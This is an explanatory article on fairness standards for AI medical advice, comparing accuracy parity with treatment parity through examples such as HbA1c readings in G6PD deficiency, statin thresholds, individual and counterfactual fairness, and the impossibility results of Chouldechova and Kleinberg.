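# Accuracy parity versus treatment parity in AI medical advice

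## Two standards of fairness for AI medical advice

AI systems estimate patients' risk of disease, read medical images, and answer health questions from patients and doctors. Whether such a system is fair to different groups of patients, such as men and women or people of different races, depends on the standard used. Accuracy parity requires the system to perform equally well for each group, while treatment parity requires it to give the same advice to patients whose cases are alike, whatever their group. Often a system cannot meet both standards, and the usual blood test for diabetes illustrates why.

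The test, HbA1c, measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in a patient's red blood cells, which gives a rough average of blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A reading of 5.7% or more is a common cut-off for further attention. Suppose two men each have a reading of 5.5%. An AI system that applies the cut-off tells both that there is nothing to follow up. But one of them has G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects red blood cells. His cells die early and have less time to pick up sugar, so his reading is too low. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a study of Africans living in the United States, reports an average drop of about 0.9 percentage points. With that adjustment, his 5.5% corresponds to roughly 6.4% in someone without the deficiency. Nobody with the deficiency in that study reached 5.7%, so the test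 missed all of those who had abnormal blood sugar on a glucose tolerance test.

G6PD deficiency affects 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men in the UK, according to *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, a study of British health records. Only about 1 in 50 affected men has a diagnosis of it. Doctors diagnosed type 2 diabetes in these men an average of 4.1 years later than in men without the deficiency. The affected men also had more damage to small blood vessels, with an odds ratio of 1.37, but the size of the extra risk is very uncertain because the interval runs from 1.01 to 1.86. Risk calculators that use HbA1c had the same error and could substantially underestimate a patient's chance of diabetes.

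Suppose a designer lowers the cut-off for Black men. The system now misses fewer of the men whose readings are falsely low, which narrows one gap in accuracy. But six in seven Black men do not have the deficiency, and they now get different advice from white men with the same blood sugar and the same healthy red cells, which breaches treatment parity. Testing for the enzyme would be better than either rule, because once the result is in, the two men at 5.5% are no longer alike in every respect that matters, and giving them different advice does not breach treatment parity. This solution works only where someone knows what makes a reading unreliable and can measure it. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are a harder case.

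Accuracy parity means that a system performs equally well for each group on a stated measure. In the strict sense, that measure is the share of correct answers. Treatment parity means that the system treats patients the same way when they are alike in every clinically relevant respect. "Treatment" here refers to how the system treats people, not to a course of therapy.

The two standards require different evidence. To check accuracy parity, an evaluator needs to know which patients turned out to be ill, and needs enough of them in each group to compare. An evaluator can check treatment parity by comparing pairs of patients without learning who was ill, but first has to decide which differences between two patients are relevant. Machine learning researchers make much the same distinction between "group fairness" and "individual fairness". In *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine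 learning for clinical trials*, Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) note that definitions of group fairness conflict with one another, and that individual fairness depends on a similarity metric, a rule for measuring how different two patients are, which someone has to choose partly on ethical grounds.

### The systems in question

Risk scores, the oldest kind, calculate a probability from a fixed list of facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results. The Framingham score for heart disease is one example. Image readers analyze X-rays, scans or photographs of the skin, and several have performed worse on darker skin. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* includes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, on 324 skin images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model was significantly less accurate at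 both detecting and ruling out melanoma in darker skin.

Regulators have cleared many of these tools on thin evidence. By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Lunde also found that existing studies seldom reported results by subgroup in any depth. Without those results, nobody can tell whether a device meets accuracy parity.

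Chatbots are the newest kind of AI medical advice and probably reach the most people. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults said in June 2026 that they used chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Black adults (35%) and Hispanic adults (39%) were more likely to use them than white adults (29%), so a chatbot that served Black and Hispanic adults worse would affect many people.

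Doctors also ask AI for medical advice. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes the use of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with AI. The platform had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and doctors often asked about areas outside their own specialty. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar area is less likely to notice when the advice is wrong for a particular kind of patient.

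A designer can leave race out of a risk score's inputs, but a chatbot works from whatever the user types, and a name or a turn of phrase may be enough to suggest that someone belongs to a particular group.

### Ill or healthy, flagged or not

Most measures of accuracy are calculated from four counts, which come from sorting patients by whether they have the condition and whether the system flagged them as having it. True positives are ill patients whom the system flagged, and false negatives are ill patients it missed. False positives are healthy patients it flagged, and true negatives are healthy patients it did not flag.

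*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a made-up example about men and women on parole that also applies to medicine if illness replaces re-arrest. Group A has 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. The system detects 300 of the ill patients, misses 200, and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 healthy patients. Group B has 1,500 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill. The system detects 600 of the ill patients, misses 400, and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 healthy patients.

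| Term | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the condition | 50% | 67% |
| False negative rate | Share of ill patients whom the system misses | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | Share of healthy patients whom the system flags as ill | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | 60% | 75% |
| Threshold | Score or reading at which the advice changes | – | – |
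| Calibration | Among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% have or develop the condition (and likewise for every other risk) | – | – |

The system is right about 60% of the patients in each group, so it meets accuracy parity in the strict sense. Both error rates match as well. Yet the advice is not worth the same to everyone who receives it. Of the patients in Group A whom the system does not flag, 40% are ill. In Group B the figure is 57%, which means that a patient there who hears "nothing to worry about" is more likely than not to be ill. The only thing that differs between the groups is the base rate. Berk and colleagues call this last sort of error "conditional use error", because it is the one that counts when somebody acts on a prediction before the truth is known. Patients and doctors are always in that position. (Nor is this a quirk of the chosen numbers: when base rates differ,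 there are mathematical limits on how many of these measures any imperfect system can equalise.)

The table has no figures for threshold or calibration because both concern the scores behind the flags, which the four counts don't include. Most systems first produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to decide what to advise. If a designer lowers the threshold, the system misses fewer ill patients but flags more healthy ones, so the designer has to judge which mistake is worse when setting it.

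A risk score is calibrated if the predicted risk matches the share of patients who fall ill. A score can be calibrated for patients as a whole but not within each group. Suppose a system gives a 10% risk to 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 50 fall ill in one group and 150 in the other. The score matches the overall rate of 10%, but it is twice the actual rate for the first group and a third below it for the second. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* that this kind of miscalibration can deepen inequities in care. The useful requirement is therefore calibration within each group.

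Chen and colleagues raise a related problem that fits the two men at 5.5% fairly well. If a model's estimates are more certain for some patients than for others, applying the same threshold to everyone can lead to poor decisions.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

This field's vocabulary developed in several places at once, much of it in work on hiring and parole, and nearly identical terms can have quite different meanings.

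*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses "treatment parity" more narrowly, to mean only that a model is group-blind, or not given the person's group as an input. This is a weak reading of equal treatment, as the paper's simulated hiring example shows. Employers in the example had hired purely on work experience, of which the men had more. A model trained to even out hiring rates, without access to applicants' sex when it made decisions, used hair length instead. It rejected some short-haired women whom a model trained without this aim would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. Two applicants with the same experience could therefore get different answers because of their hair, even though the model was group-blind. Lipton and colleagues also prove that a group-blind model can reproduce any rule that uses group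 openly, if the other inputs fully reveal a person's group. Medical records contain many clues to a person's group, including addresses, languages and long histories of care.

"Treatment equality" is a different standard from treatment parity, despite the similar name. Berk and colleagues define it as having the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. In the example above, the ratio is 200 to 200 in Group A and 400 to 200 in Group B, so treatment equality fails even though the groups have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. They also give a retuned version in which the system misses only 200 patients in Group B, which makes the ratios match. But the false negative rate in Group B falls to 20%, against 40% in Group A, and the share of correct answers rises to 73%, against 60%, so the system no longer has accuracy parity. In neither version does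 the ratio show whether two similar patients got the same advice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also criticizes the name as misleading, and adds that the original definition never specifies which principle of justice the ratio is supposed to serve.

Demographic parity means that the system makes a recommendation at the same rate in each group, such as referring the same share of men and women to a specialist. Lipton and colleagues call this "impact parity". It may make sense for jobs or loans, but it is an odd goal for most medical advice, because a group with more illness needs more referrals. The system in the example comes close to demographic parity, flagging 50% of Group A and 53% of Group B, although illness is a third more common in Group B.

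"Accuracy parity" can itself mean different things. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) separates "classification parity", which requires equal false positive and false negative rates, from "forecasting accuracy parity", which requires predictions of each outcome to come true equally often in every group. Groups A and B have classification parity but not forecasting accuracy parity. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a system is "equally accurate for all groups" unless the developer names the measure.

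### The order of the work

Anyone building or judging such a system first has to decide which patients count as similar, because treatment parity can't be defined without that decision. The next step is to choose a measure of accuracy and compare it between groups. If there is a gap, the cause may be the inputs, as it was with HbA1c, or the outcome the system learned to predict. Both should be checked before anyone debates whether a risk score should use race, because otherwise race may be used to compensate for a fault that could have been fixed. Chatbots need a separate test, using matched patients who differ only in group. The remaining steps are to repair any gap that is left, counting who gains and who loses, and to address the requirements of anti-discrimination law. If the two standards still conflict, somebody has to choose between them and give reasons.

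## Deciding which patients count as similar

A young, obese person and an old, fit one may have a similar risk of stroke, even though their medical records look very different. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) uses this pair to explain why nobody can measure similarity just by subtracting one patient's record from another's. People have to judge which differences matter for the decision at hand.

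There are three main ways to decide which patients count as similar. Under group-blindness, patients whose records match in everything but group get the same advice. Under counterfactual sameness, a patient's advice must stay the same if the patient had belonged to another group. Under a similarity metric, each pair of patients is assigned a distance, which limits how much their advice may differ.

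These interpretations can give opposite results for the same system. For example, a system might flag every patient whose HbA1c is at least 5.7% and never ask about race. A Black man with G6PD deficiency has an HbA1c of 5.5%, but it would be about 6.4% without the deficiency. The system passes the group-blind test because it ignores race. It probably fails the counterfactual test, because a white man is much less likely to have the deficiency, and without it this patient's HbA1c would have been high enough for the system to flag him. Under a similarity metric, the result depends on whether the metric matches patients by HbA1c or by actual blood sugar. If it uses HbA1c, the system passes because it treats him like any other man at 5.5%. If it uses blood sugar, the system fails because it gives him different advice from a man without the deficiency whose HbA1c is about 6.4%.

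The readings also differ in what information a designer may use. A group-blind system may use proxies for race, such as an address, but never race itself, even to correct a test that is inaccurate for one group. Counterfactual sameness also rules out proxies when race causes them to differ. A similarity metric can include race if its designer thinks race matters for the decision.

### The condition of Dwork and colleagues

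Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into an inequality, and researchers now call the resulting standard individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two patients, and d(x, y) is the distance between them under the similarity metric. M is the system, and M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible piece of advice for patient x. D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. In words, the distance between two patients' advice probabilities can be no greater than the distance between the patients. If the advice is yes or no, D is the difference between the two patients' chances of a yes. With more options, one common version of D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all the options.

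The condition constrains only probabilities, so a system that tosses a coin to choose each patient's advice satisfies it, even though two identical patients may receive different advice.

A system can also satisfy the condition easily by giving everyone the same advice. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose, from all the systems that meet the condition, the one whose mistakes cause the smallest loss. They show that a computer can find this system efficiently. They also want the metric to be public, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, so that a company can't decide for itself which customers are alike.

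### When similar treatment gives equal rates

A system that treats similar patients similarly may still recommend a treatment much more often in one group than in another. How large this gap can be depends on how different the groups are. One measure of that difference is the earthmover distance, which is the smallest possible average distance within pairs when every patient in one group is paired with a patient in the other. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap in recommendation rates can't exceed this distance. If no two patients are more than 1 apart, some system that treats similar patients similarly has a gap of exactly that size.

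Suppose the distance between two patients is the difference in their risk. In one group, half the patients have a 6% risk and half have a 10% risk. In the other, half have an 8% risk and half have a 12% risk. Pairing the 6% patients with the 8% patients and the 10% patients with the 12% patients gives the smallest average distance, 0.02, so the recommendation rates can differ by at most two percentage points. If everyone in the second group had a 48% risk instead, the average distance would be 0.40 and the rates could differ by up to 40 points.

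Dwork and colleagues worry about the second situation in lending, where most members of a minority may have low credit scores and the condition does nothing to stop lenders from driving them away. They suggest a version that requires equal rates across groups, keeps the condition within each group, and relaxes it between groups. For medical advice, requiring equal rates has the same drawback as demographic parity.

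Treating similar patients alike doesn't guarantee accuracy parity either. A system that tells every patient there is nothing to worry about treats similar patients identically, but if 50% of one group and 67% of another are ill, it is right about 50% of the first group and only 33% of the second. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, makes a similar objection using a university admissions system that rejects every applicant. It treats similar applicants alike, but able applicants can still complain that it is unfair.

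Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, try to build accuracy into the definition. They count two people as similar only if their records match on everything except sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age. The system must give the correct answer for a person, and an answer close to it for every such counterpart. In the strictest version the answers must be identical, which they prove makes error rates and recommendation rates equal across groups of matched people.

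The proof assumes that counterparts share the same true outcome, which is often false in medicine. Suppose a Black woman and a white woman have identical records, but only one goes on to have a heart attack. A system that treats them alike must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Li and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and individual fairness over earlier methods, but they used data about income, credit and re-arrest, where they could create counterparts by changing the sensitive attributes.

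### A cut-off at 10%

Statins lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In England, *Quality statement 3* (2015, updated 2025) from the health guidance body NICE sets 10% as the ten-year risk above which adults should be prescribed a high-intensity statin or an alternative. Suppose an AI system recommends statins to every patient with a risk of at least 10% and to no one else. One patient has a risk of 9% and another 11%. If the metric is the difference in risk, they are 0.02 apart, so their chances of a recommendation may differ by at most 0.02. The system gives them chances of 0 and 1, a difference fifty times the limit.

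The metric is part of the problem. If the distance between two patients is the difference in their risk, their chances of getting a recommendation can't differ by more than that. A system that always recommends statins to patients at 40% risk would then have to recommend them at least 62% of the time to a patient at 2% risk, which no doctor would accept. Dwork and colleagues note that this version of the condition needs a metric that puts very dissimilar people at a distance close to 1.

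A designer could multiply the differences by ten. The two patients would then be 0.2 apart, and the chance of a statin recommendation could rise steadily from 0 at 5% risk to 1 at 15%. The patient at 9% would get a recommendation with probability 0.4 and the patient at 11% with probability 0.6. This meets the condition, but only by making recommendations partly random. A fixed cutoff fails the condition whatever the multiplier, because there will always be patients just below and just above it who are too close together to be treated so differently. A metric could declare that everyone below 10% is completely different from everyone above, but that would just copy the rule into the metric. Fleisher cites a parallel argument about law by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age, while versions weak enough to allow one do little to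 promote justice.

According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, NICE estimated that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk take a statin, about 20 of the 50 who would otherwise develop heart disease or have a stroke over ten years will avoid it. If the same two-fifths proportion holds at higher risks, statins would protect about 36 in 1,000 patients at 9% and 44 in 1,000 at 11%. These benefits are close, so it is hard to justify offering a statin to a patient at 11% and nothing to one at 9%.

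Guidelines have been moving away from such abrupt changes. The draft guidance in the Pulse report kept the 10% threshold but let doctors consider a statin below it if the patient wanted one or the score might be too low. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises the 2026 US guideline, which has several smaller steps. Doctors consider a statin after a discussion at 3%, recommend one at 5%, and recommend a high-intensity one at 10%. Both of our patients would get a statin, perhaps at the same intensity, since high intensity also has a benefit near the top of the 5% to 10% band, according to the guideline.

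Small differences in advice still breach the condition if D treats a moderate-intensity and a high-intensity statin as entirely different advice. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses a better-fitting definition, which also measures the distance between decisions. People within a chosen distance of each other must get decisions within a chosen distance of each other.

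The example is therefore a much stronger argument against all-or-nothing advice, and against raw risk differences as a metric, than against thresholds. A published threshold is easy to check and can be the same for every group. The greater danger to treatment parity is an error in the risk estimate that affects one group more than another. If a patient's true risk is 11% but is estimated at 9%, the patient wrongly falls below a 10% threshold.

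### The judgement inside the metric

Fleisher's main objection is that choosing a metric already requires a judgement about what is fair. He compares two university admissions systems. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do succeed more often there because the university and the job market are racist. The other has learned from a university that adds points to Black applicants' test scores. Either system can satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition with a suitably chosen metric, so the condition can't determine which is fair.

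Suppose a treatment needs frequent monitoring, and patients who live two hours from the hospital often miss appointments. There is a clinical reason to count them as different from patients who live next door, but distance may also track income and race, and the hospital could perhaps arrange monitoring nearer home. The mathematical inequality does not determine whether the two groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues suggested starting from AALIM, a cardiology project that looks for past patients who resemble the current one. Fleisher replies that such a project is unlikely to include the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs.

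He also doubts that a single number can always express similarity. An admissions committee might be unable to choose between two very different applicants. One then improves her application by gaining 20 points on a retaken test, but the committee still can't choose. If the two had been equally close to the ideal applicant, the extra points should have settled the choice. This is less of a problem for heart disease, where patients can be compared by risk, than for advice on whether a frail patient should have surgery, which may involve weighing a longer life against independence.

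One reply is to learn the metric from experts. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) gives a way to do this, but it needs error-free comparisons and some numerical answers about how far apart two people are. The method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) needs only comparisons and allows for mistakes. For example, an expert might look at three chest X-rays and say whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence of pneumonia. An algorithm then uses many such answers to estimate how much each feature should contribute to the distance.

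The method assumes that experts make more mistakes when the choice is close. If the squared distances to the two X-rays are 1 and 2, an expert picks the nearer one about 73% of the time, and if they are 1 and 5, about 98%. Under these assumptions, the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of cases grows. But collecting more answers corrects only for random mistakes. If most doctors take the same pain less seriously in women, the algorithm will learn that bias too, and more answers will only make it look better established. Fleisher raises this as his second objection and suggests checking any learned metric against group measures of fairness, which can reveal a bias that the experts share.

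Measuring similarity automatically removes the need for expert judgments, but it doesn't settle which patients are clinically similar. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) paired medical exam questions by the similarity of their text, then told a language model to give consistent answers to similar cases and to ignore sensitive attributes unless they were clinically relevant. On 1,273 questions, accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness instruction, though, because the model also saw two related questions together and reviewed conflicting answers. Similar wording is also a poor guide to clinical similarity. Two long case histories may differ only in the word "pregnant", but that difference may change which drugs are safe.

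A more promising reply, at least in medicine, is to define similarity by patients' true condition. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the "construct space", which holds the features a decision should depend on, from the "observed space" of recorded data. They show that a system working from records can guarantee fairness only if distances between people in the records nearly match the true distances. The two men with HbA1c readings of 5.5% have identical records but different blood sugar levels.

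Friedler and colleagues give the example of universities, which can't directly measure an applicant's potential. Doctors, however, can often use a slower or more expensive test to find what a cheap one missed. They can give it to a sample of patients from each group to check whether the records are good enough. This separates measurement errors from disagreements about fairness, but it can't settle those disagreements, such as whether distance from the hospital should count.

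### The same patient of another race

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, applied counterfactual sameness to hospital records. Their method needs a causal model, which describes how a patient's group and unrecorded background factors produce the medical record and the outcome. The method infers the background factors from the real record, changes the group, and calculates what the record and prediction would then have been. If race affects which diagnoses a patient receives, changing the patient's race also changes the diagnoses in the record. Counterfactual fairness in its original form requires the distribution of predictions to be the same for the real and altered records.

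Pfohl and colleagues relax the requirement so that it applies only when the real and imagined patients have the same outcome. They tested this version on 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford, predicting who would stay at least seven days and who would die there. When the model was trained without a penalty for unequal predictions, changing a Black patient to any other group on average lowered the predicted chance of a long stay, even when the outcome did not change. Training with the penalty greatly reduced these differences.

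The penalty reduced accuracy more for predicting deaths than for predicting long stays. Pfohl and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. For long stays, the AUC was 0.851 in an ordinary model and 0.843 with the strongest penalty. For deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.800, a serious loss. The AUC for long stays fell by 0.015 among Black patients and 0.010 among white patients, but the test set contained only about 520 Black patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

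Nobody can check these results against what would have happened had a patient been of another race. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that different causal models can fit the same records equally well but predict different outcomes for that counterfactual patient. A system that passes under the chosen model may therefore be unfair in reality, and more records of the same kind would not reveal it.

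The Phrase "the same patient of another race" is also unclear. For a 60-year-old Black woman with high blood pressure, it could mean changing only the race on her form. A group-blind system passes that test automatically, but the test is still useful for chatbots, because an auditor can change a patient's stated group and compare the advice. The phrase could also mean imagining that she had been white from birth. She might then have lived elsewhere, received different care, and perhaps never developed high blood pressure. Requiring the same prediction for the real and imagined women could mean ignoring the real patient's blood pressure, which would be bad medicine.

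Some researchers allow a patient's group to affect the prediction only through certain routes. A designer might accept an effect through blood pressure but not through the hospital the patient attended. That rule seems sensible to me for medicine, but the designer again has to decide which differences matter.

Age is harder still, because it is unclear in what sense a 25-year-old version of an 80-year-old would be the same patient. Pfohl and colleagues treated age as a sensitive attribute too, although 3.6% of their patients aged 65 or over died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30.

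### Writing the standard down

A designer should write down the similarity standard before training or buying a system, when nobody yet knows which version would make the product look good. The standard should cover one decision at a time, since patients who are alike for one decision may be unlike for another. It should list the features that may change the advice, with a clinical reason for each, and also the tempting ones that may not. For statins, part of the list might look like this:

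| Feature | May it change the advice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke | Yes | Patients at higher risk have more to gain |
| LDL cholesterol | Yes | A high level can justify a statin even when ten-year risk is low |
| Pre-eclampsia or early menopause | Yes | Both can raise risk, although they occur only in women |
| The patient's own wishes | Yes | The patient lives with the benefits and side effects |
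| Ability to pay | No | It does not change what the drug would do |
| Race | Undecided | The designer should first check the inputs and the training target |

Each entry also needs a note on how the system measures the feature and for whom the measurement is unreliable. The entry for HbA1c, for example, would list G6PD deficiency and give an alternative test. The designer should then state how large a difference must be before the advice may change, preferably with example patients. For instance, patients with an HbA1c of 9% and 11% might get different doses, but the system should not recommend a statin to only one of them.

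The document should name the people who decide. Doctors can judge whether a feature affects how much a treatment helps, but they have no special authority on whether a long journey to hospital should count against someone. Patients from the affected groups should have a say in that, and a named person or committee should sign the result, publish it and hear challenges to it.

Those challenges must be possible in practice. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. For a medical system, that evidence could be two records that the standard counts as alike and the different advice the patients received. If no set of records could ever prove a breach, the standard is too vague and should be rewritten.

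## Comparing accuracy between groups, and why it cannot be equal on every measure

Once a designer has written down which patients count as alike, the next step is to compare the system's accuracy between groups. The most obvious measure, the share of correct answers, is often a poor one. Defrance and De Bie (2023) point out that it treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. In medicine they seldom are, since a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm may lead only to another scan. It can also make a useless system look good. If 10% of a group is ill, a system that flags nobody is correct for 90% of the group.

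### Choosing a measure from the harm

The designer should ask who suffers when the system is wrong, and choose the measure that counts those people.

If the main danger is that ill patients go without care, the false negative rate is the measure to compare. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in several underserved groups, including Hispanic women, and so could have delayed their care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the same measure for a screening test that leads only to a second look, where a false alarm does fairly little harm.

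The false positive rate matters more when a flag leads directly to something unpleasant or risky, such as a biopsy. Sometimes both rates matter. Gao and colleagues cite a study of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where a missed infection left a patient without proper monitoring and a false alarm led to needless tests.

Positive predictive value matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a flag. Gao and colleagues reported that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was less sensitive for women aged 40 to 49 than for older women. If its marks were also wrong more often for the younger women, radiologists might start to ignore them and miss cancers the software had found.

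Calibration matters when the advice is a number. A doctor who compares every patient's risk with a single threshold needs a predicted risk of 10% to mean the same thing in each group.

A designer who cares about both kinds of error can also weight them. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) counted a missed heart condition as three times as bad as a false alarm in *On Fairness and Calibration*. The weights, like the similarity standard, should be written down before anyone sees the results.

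### How many patients a comparison needs

The false negative rate depends only on patients who are ill, so a test on thousands of people can still include too few ill patients to estimate it precisely. Suppose a system misses 3 of the 10 ill patients in a small group. Its false negative rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to tell whether the system is good or bad. If it misses 30 of 100 ill patients, the interval is still about 21% to 40%.

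To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 35%, an evaluator needs roughly 1,400 ill patients in each group. If one patient in ten is ill, each group must include about 14,000 patients. A small study that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence of equal accuracy. Evaluators can also find gaps that aren't real. An evaluator who makes twenty comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent gap even if the system is equally accurate for everyone.

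### The equation that links the measures

The measures constrain one another, so adding more patients will not remove every gap. An argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, made this clear. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this equal reliability made some imbalance in error rates inevitable, because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data).

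The proof takes three steps. Let a group have N patients and a base rate of p, and let FNR, FPR and PPV stand for the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value.

1. The group has pN ill patients, and the system flags pN(1−FNR) of them.
2. PPV is the share of flagged patients who are ill, so for every ill patient flagged there are (1−PPV)/PPV healthy patients flagged. The number of false positives is therefore pN(1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV.
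3. The group has (1−p)N healthy patients. Dividing the false positives by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flagged patient really is ill. Here is the result for two groups of 1,000 patients:

| | 20% group | 10% group |
|---|---|---|
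| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 60 | 30 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Healthy patients not flagged | 660 | 830 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.8% |
| Share correct | 80% | 90% |

The system finds the same proportion of ill patients in each group, and its flags are correct equally often. But a healthy person in the 20% group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. The system also fails accuracy parity in the strict sense, because when FNR and PPV are equal, the share of wrong answers is proportional to the base rate. The group with twice the rate of illness therefore has twice the rate of wrong answers.

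The designer can choose which measure is unequal. The system could lower the false positive rate in the 20% group to 7.8% and keep PPV at 50%, but it would then miss 69% of the ill patients in that group instead of 30%. Alternatively, both groups could have a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 17.5%, but a flag would then be right 50% of the time in the 20% group and only 31% in the 10% group.

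Chouldechova leans towards letting PPV differ between groups, at least in some cases, but was considering courts that punish people for a high score. In medicine, patients who are flagged usually get care, so the worst error is often missing someone who needs it.

Defrance and De Bie examined seven common measures that can be calculated from the four counts. They found that groups with different base rates can be equal on any two of these measures at once, and on some sets of three, but not on any set of four.

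### The same conflict in risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores used to set those flags. The three requirements they considered are that the score is calibrated within each group, that ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy patients do too.

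Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of ill patients. If a score is calibrated, 10% of the patients given a risk of 10% are ill, so the scores of those patients add up to the number of ill people among them. The same is true at every other score. All the scores in a group therefore add up to its number of ill patients, and the group's average score is its base rate, p. That average is also (1−p)x + py, so:

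(1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1−p)x = p(1−y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for both base rates. It can be rearranged as x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). When the base rates differ, p/(1−p) differs too, so the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, where every ill patient has a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%. Without such perfect prediction, all three requirements can hold only if the base rates are equal.

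For example, suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and ill patients average 60% in each. Healthy patients must then average 10% in a group where 20% are ill, and 4.4% in a group where 10% are ill. Healthy patients in the first group therefore score more than twice as high, on average, as healthy patients in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that the proof applies to scores from any source, including human judgement, so replacing the system with a doctor would not remove the conflict.

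### One rule, different error rates

Neither proof is about patients who are alike, but both relate to treatment parity when a system applies one rule to features that both groups share, such as age and test results.

A group's false negative rate is an average over its ill patients, so it depends on what their records look like. If ill patients in one group tend to have less alarming records, the rule will miss a larger share of them, even though it treats identical records identically. Similarly, the false positive rate depends on the records of healthy patients.

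Suppose missing an ill patient is four times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient with risk r, the expected harm of not flagging is 4r, and the expected harm of flagging is 1−r. Flagging is better when the risk is above 20%, so the designer sets the threshold at 20% for everyone. Suppose also that patients have one of three kinds of record, with risks of 5%, 25% and 50%, and that each kind carries the same risk in both groups. The groups differ only in how many patients have each kind.

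| | 20% group | 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 500, of whom 25 are ill | 800, of whom 40 are ill |
| Patients at 25% risk (flagged) | 300, of whom 75 are ill | 160, of whom 40 are ill |
| Patients at 50% risk (flagged) | 200, of whom 100 are ill | 40, of whom 20 are ill |
| False negative rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40.6% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 30% |
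| Share correct | 65% | 82% |

The scores are exactly right in both groups, and patients with the same record always get the same advice. Yet the system misses ill patients in the 10% group more than three times as often as in the other group. To cut the 10% group's false negative rate to 12.5%, it would have to breach treatment parity by flagging 550 of that group's 800 patients at 5% risk while still flagging none at 5% risk in the other group.

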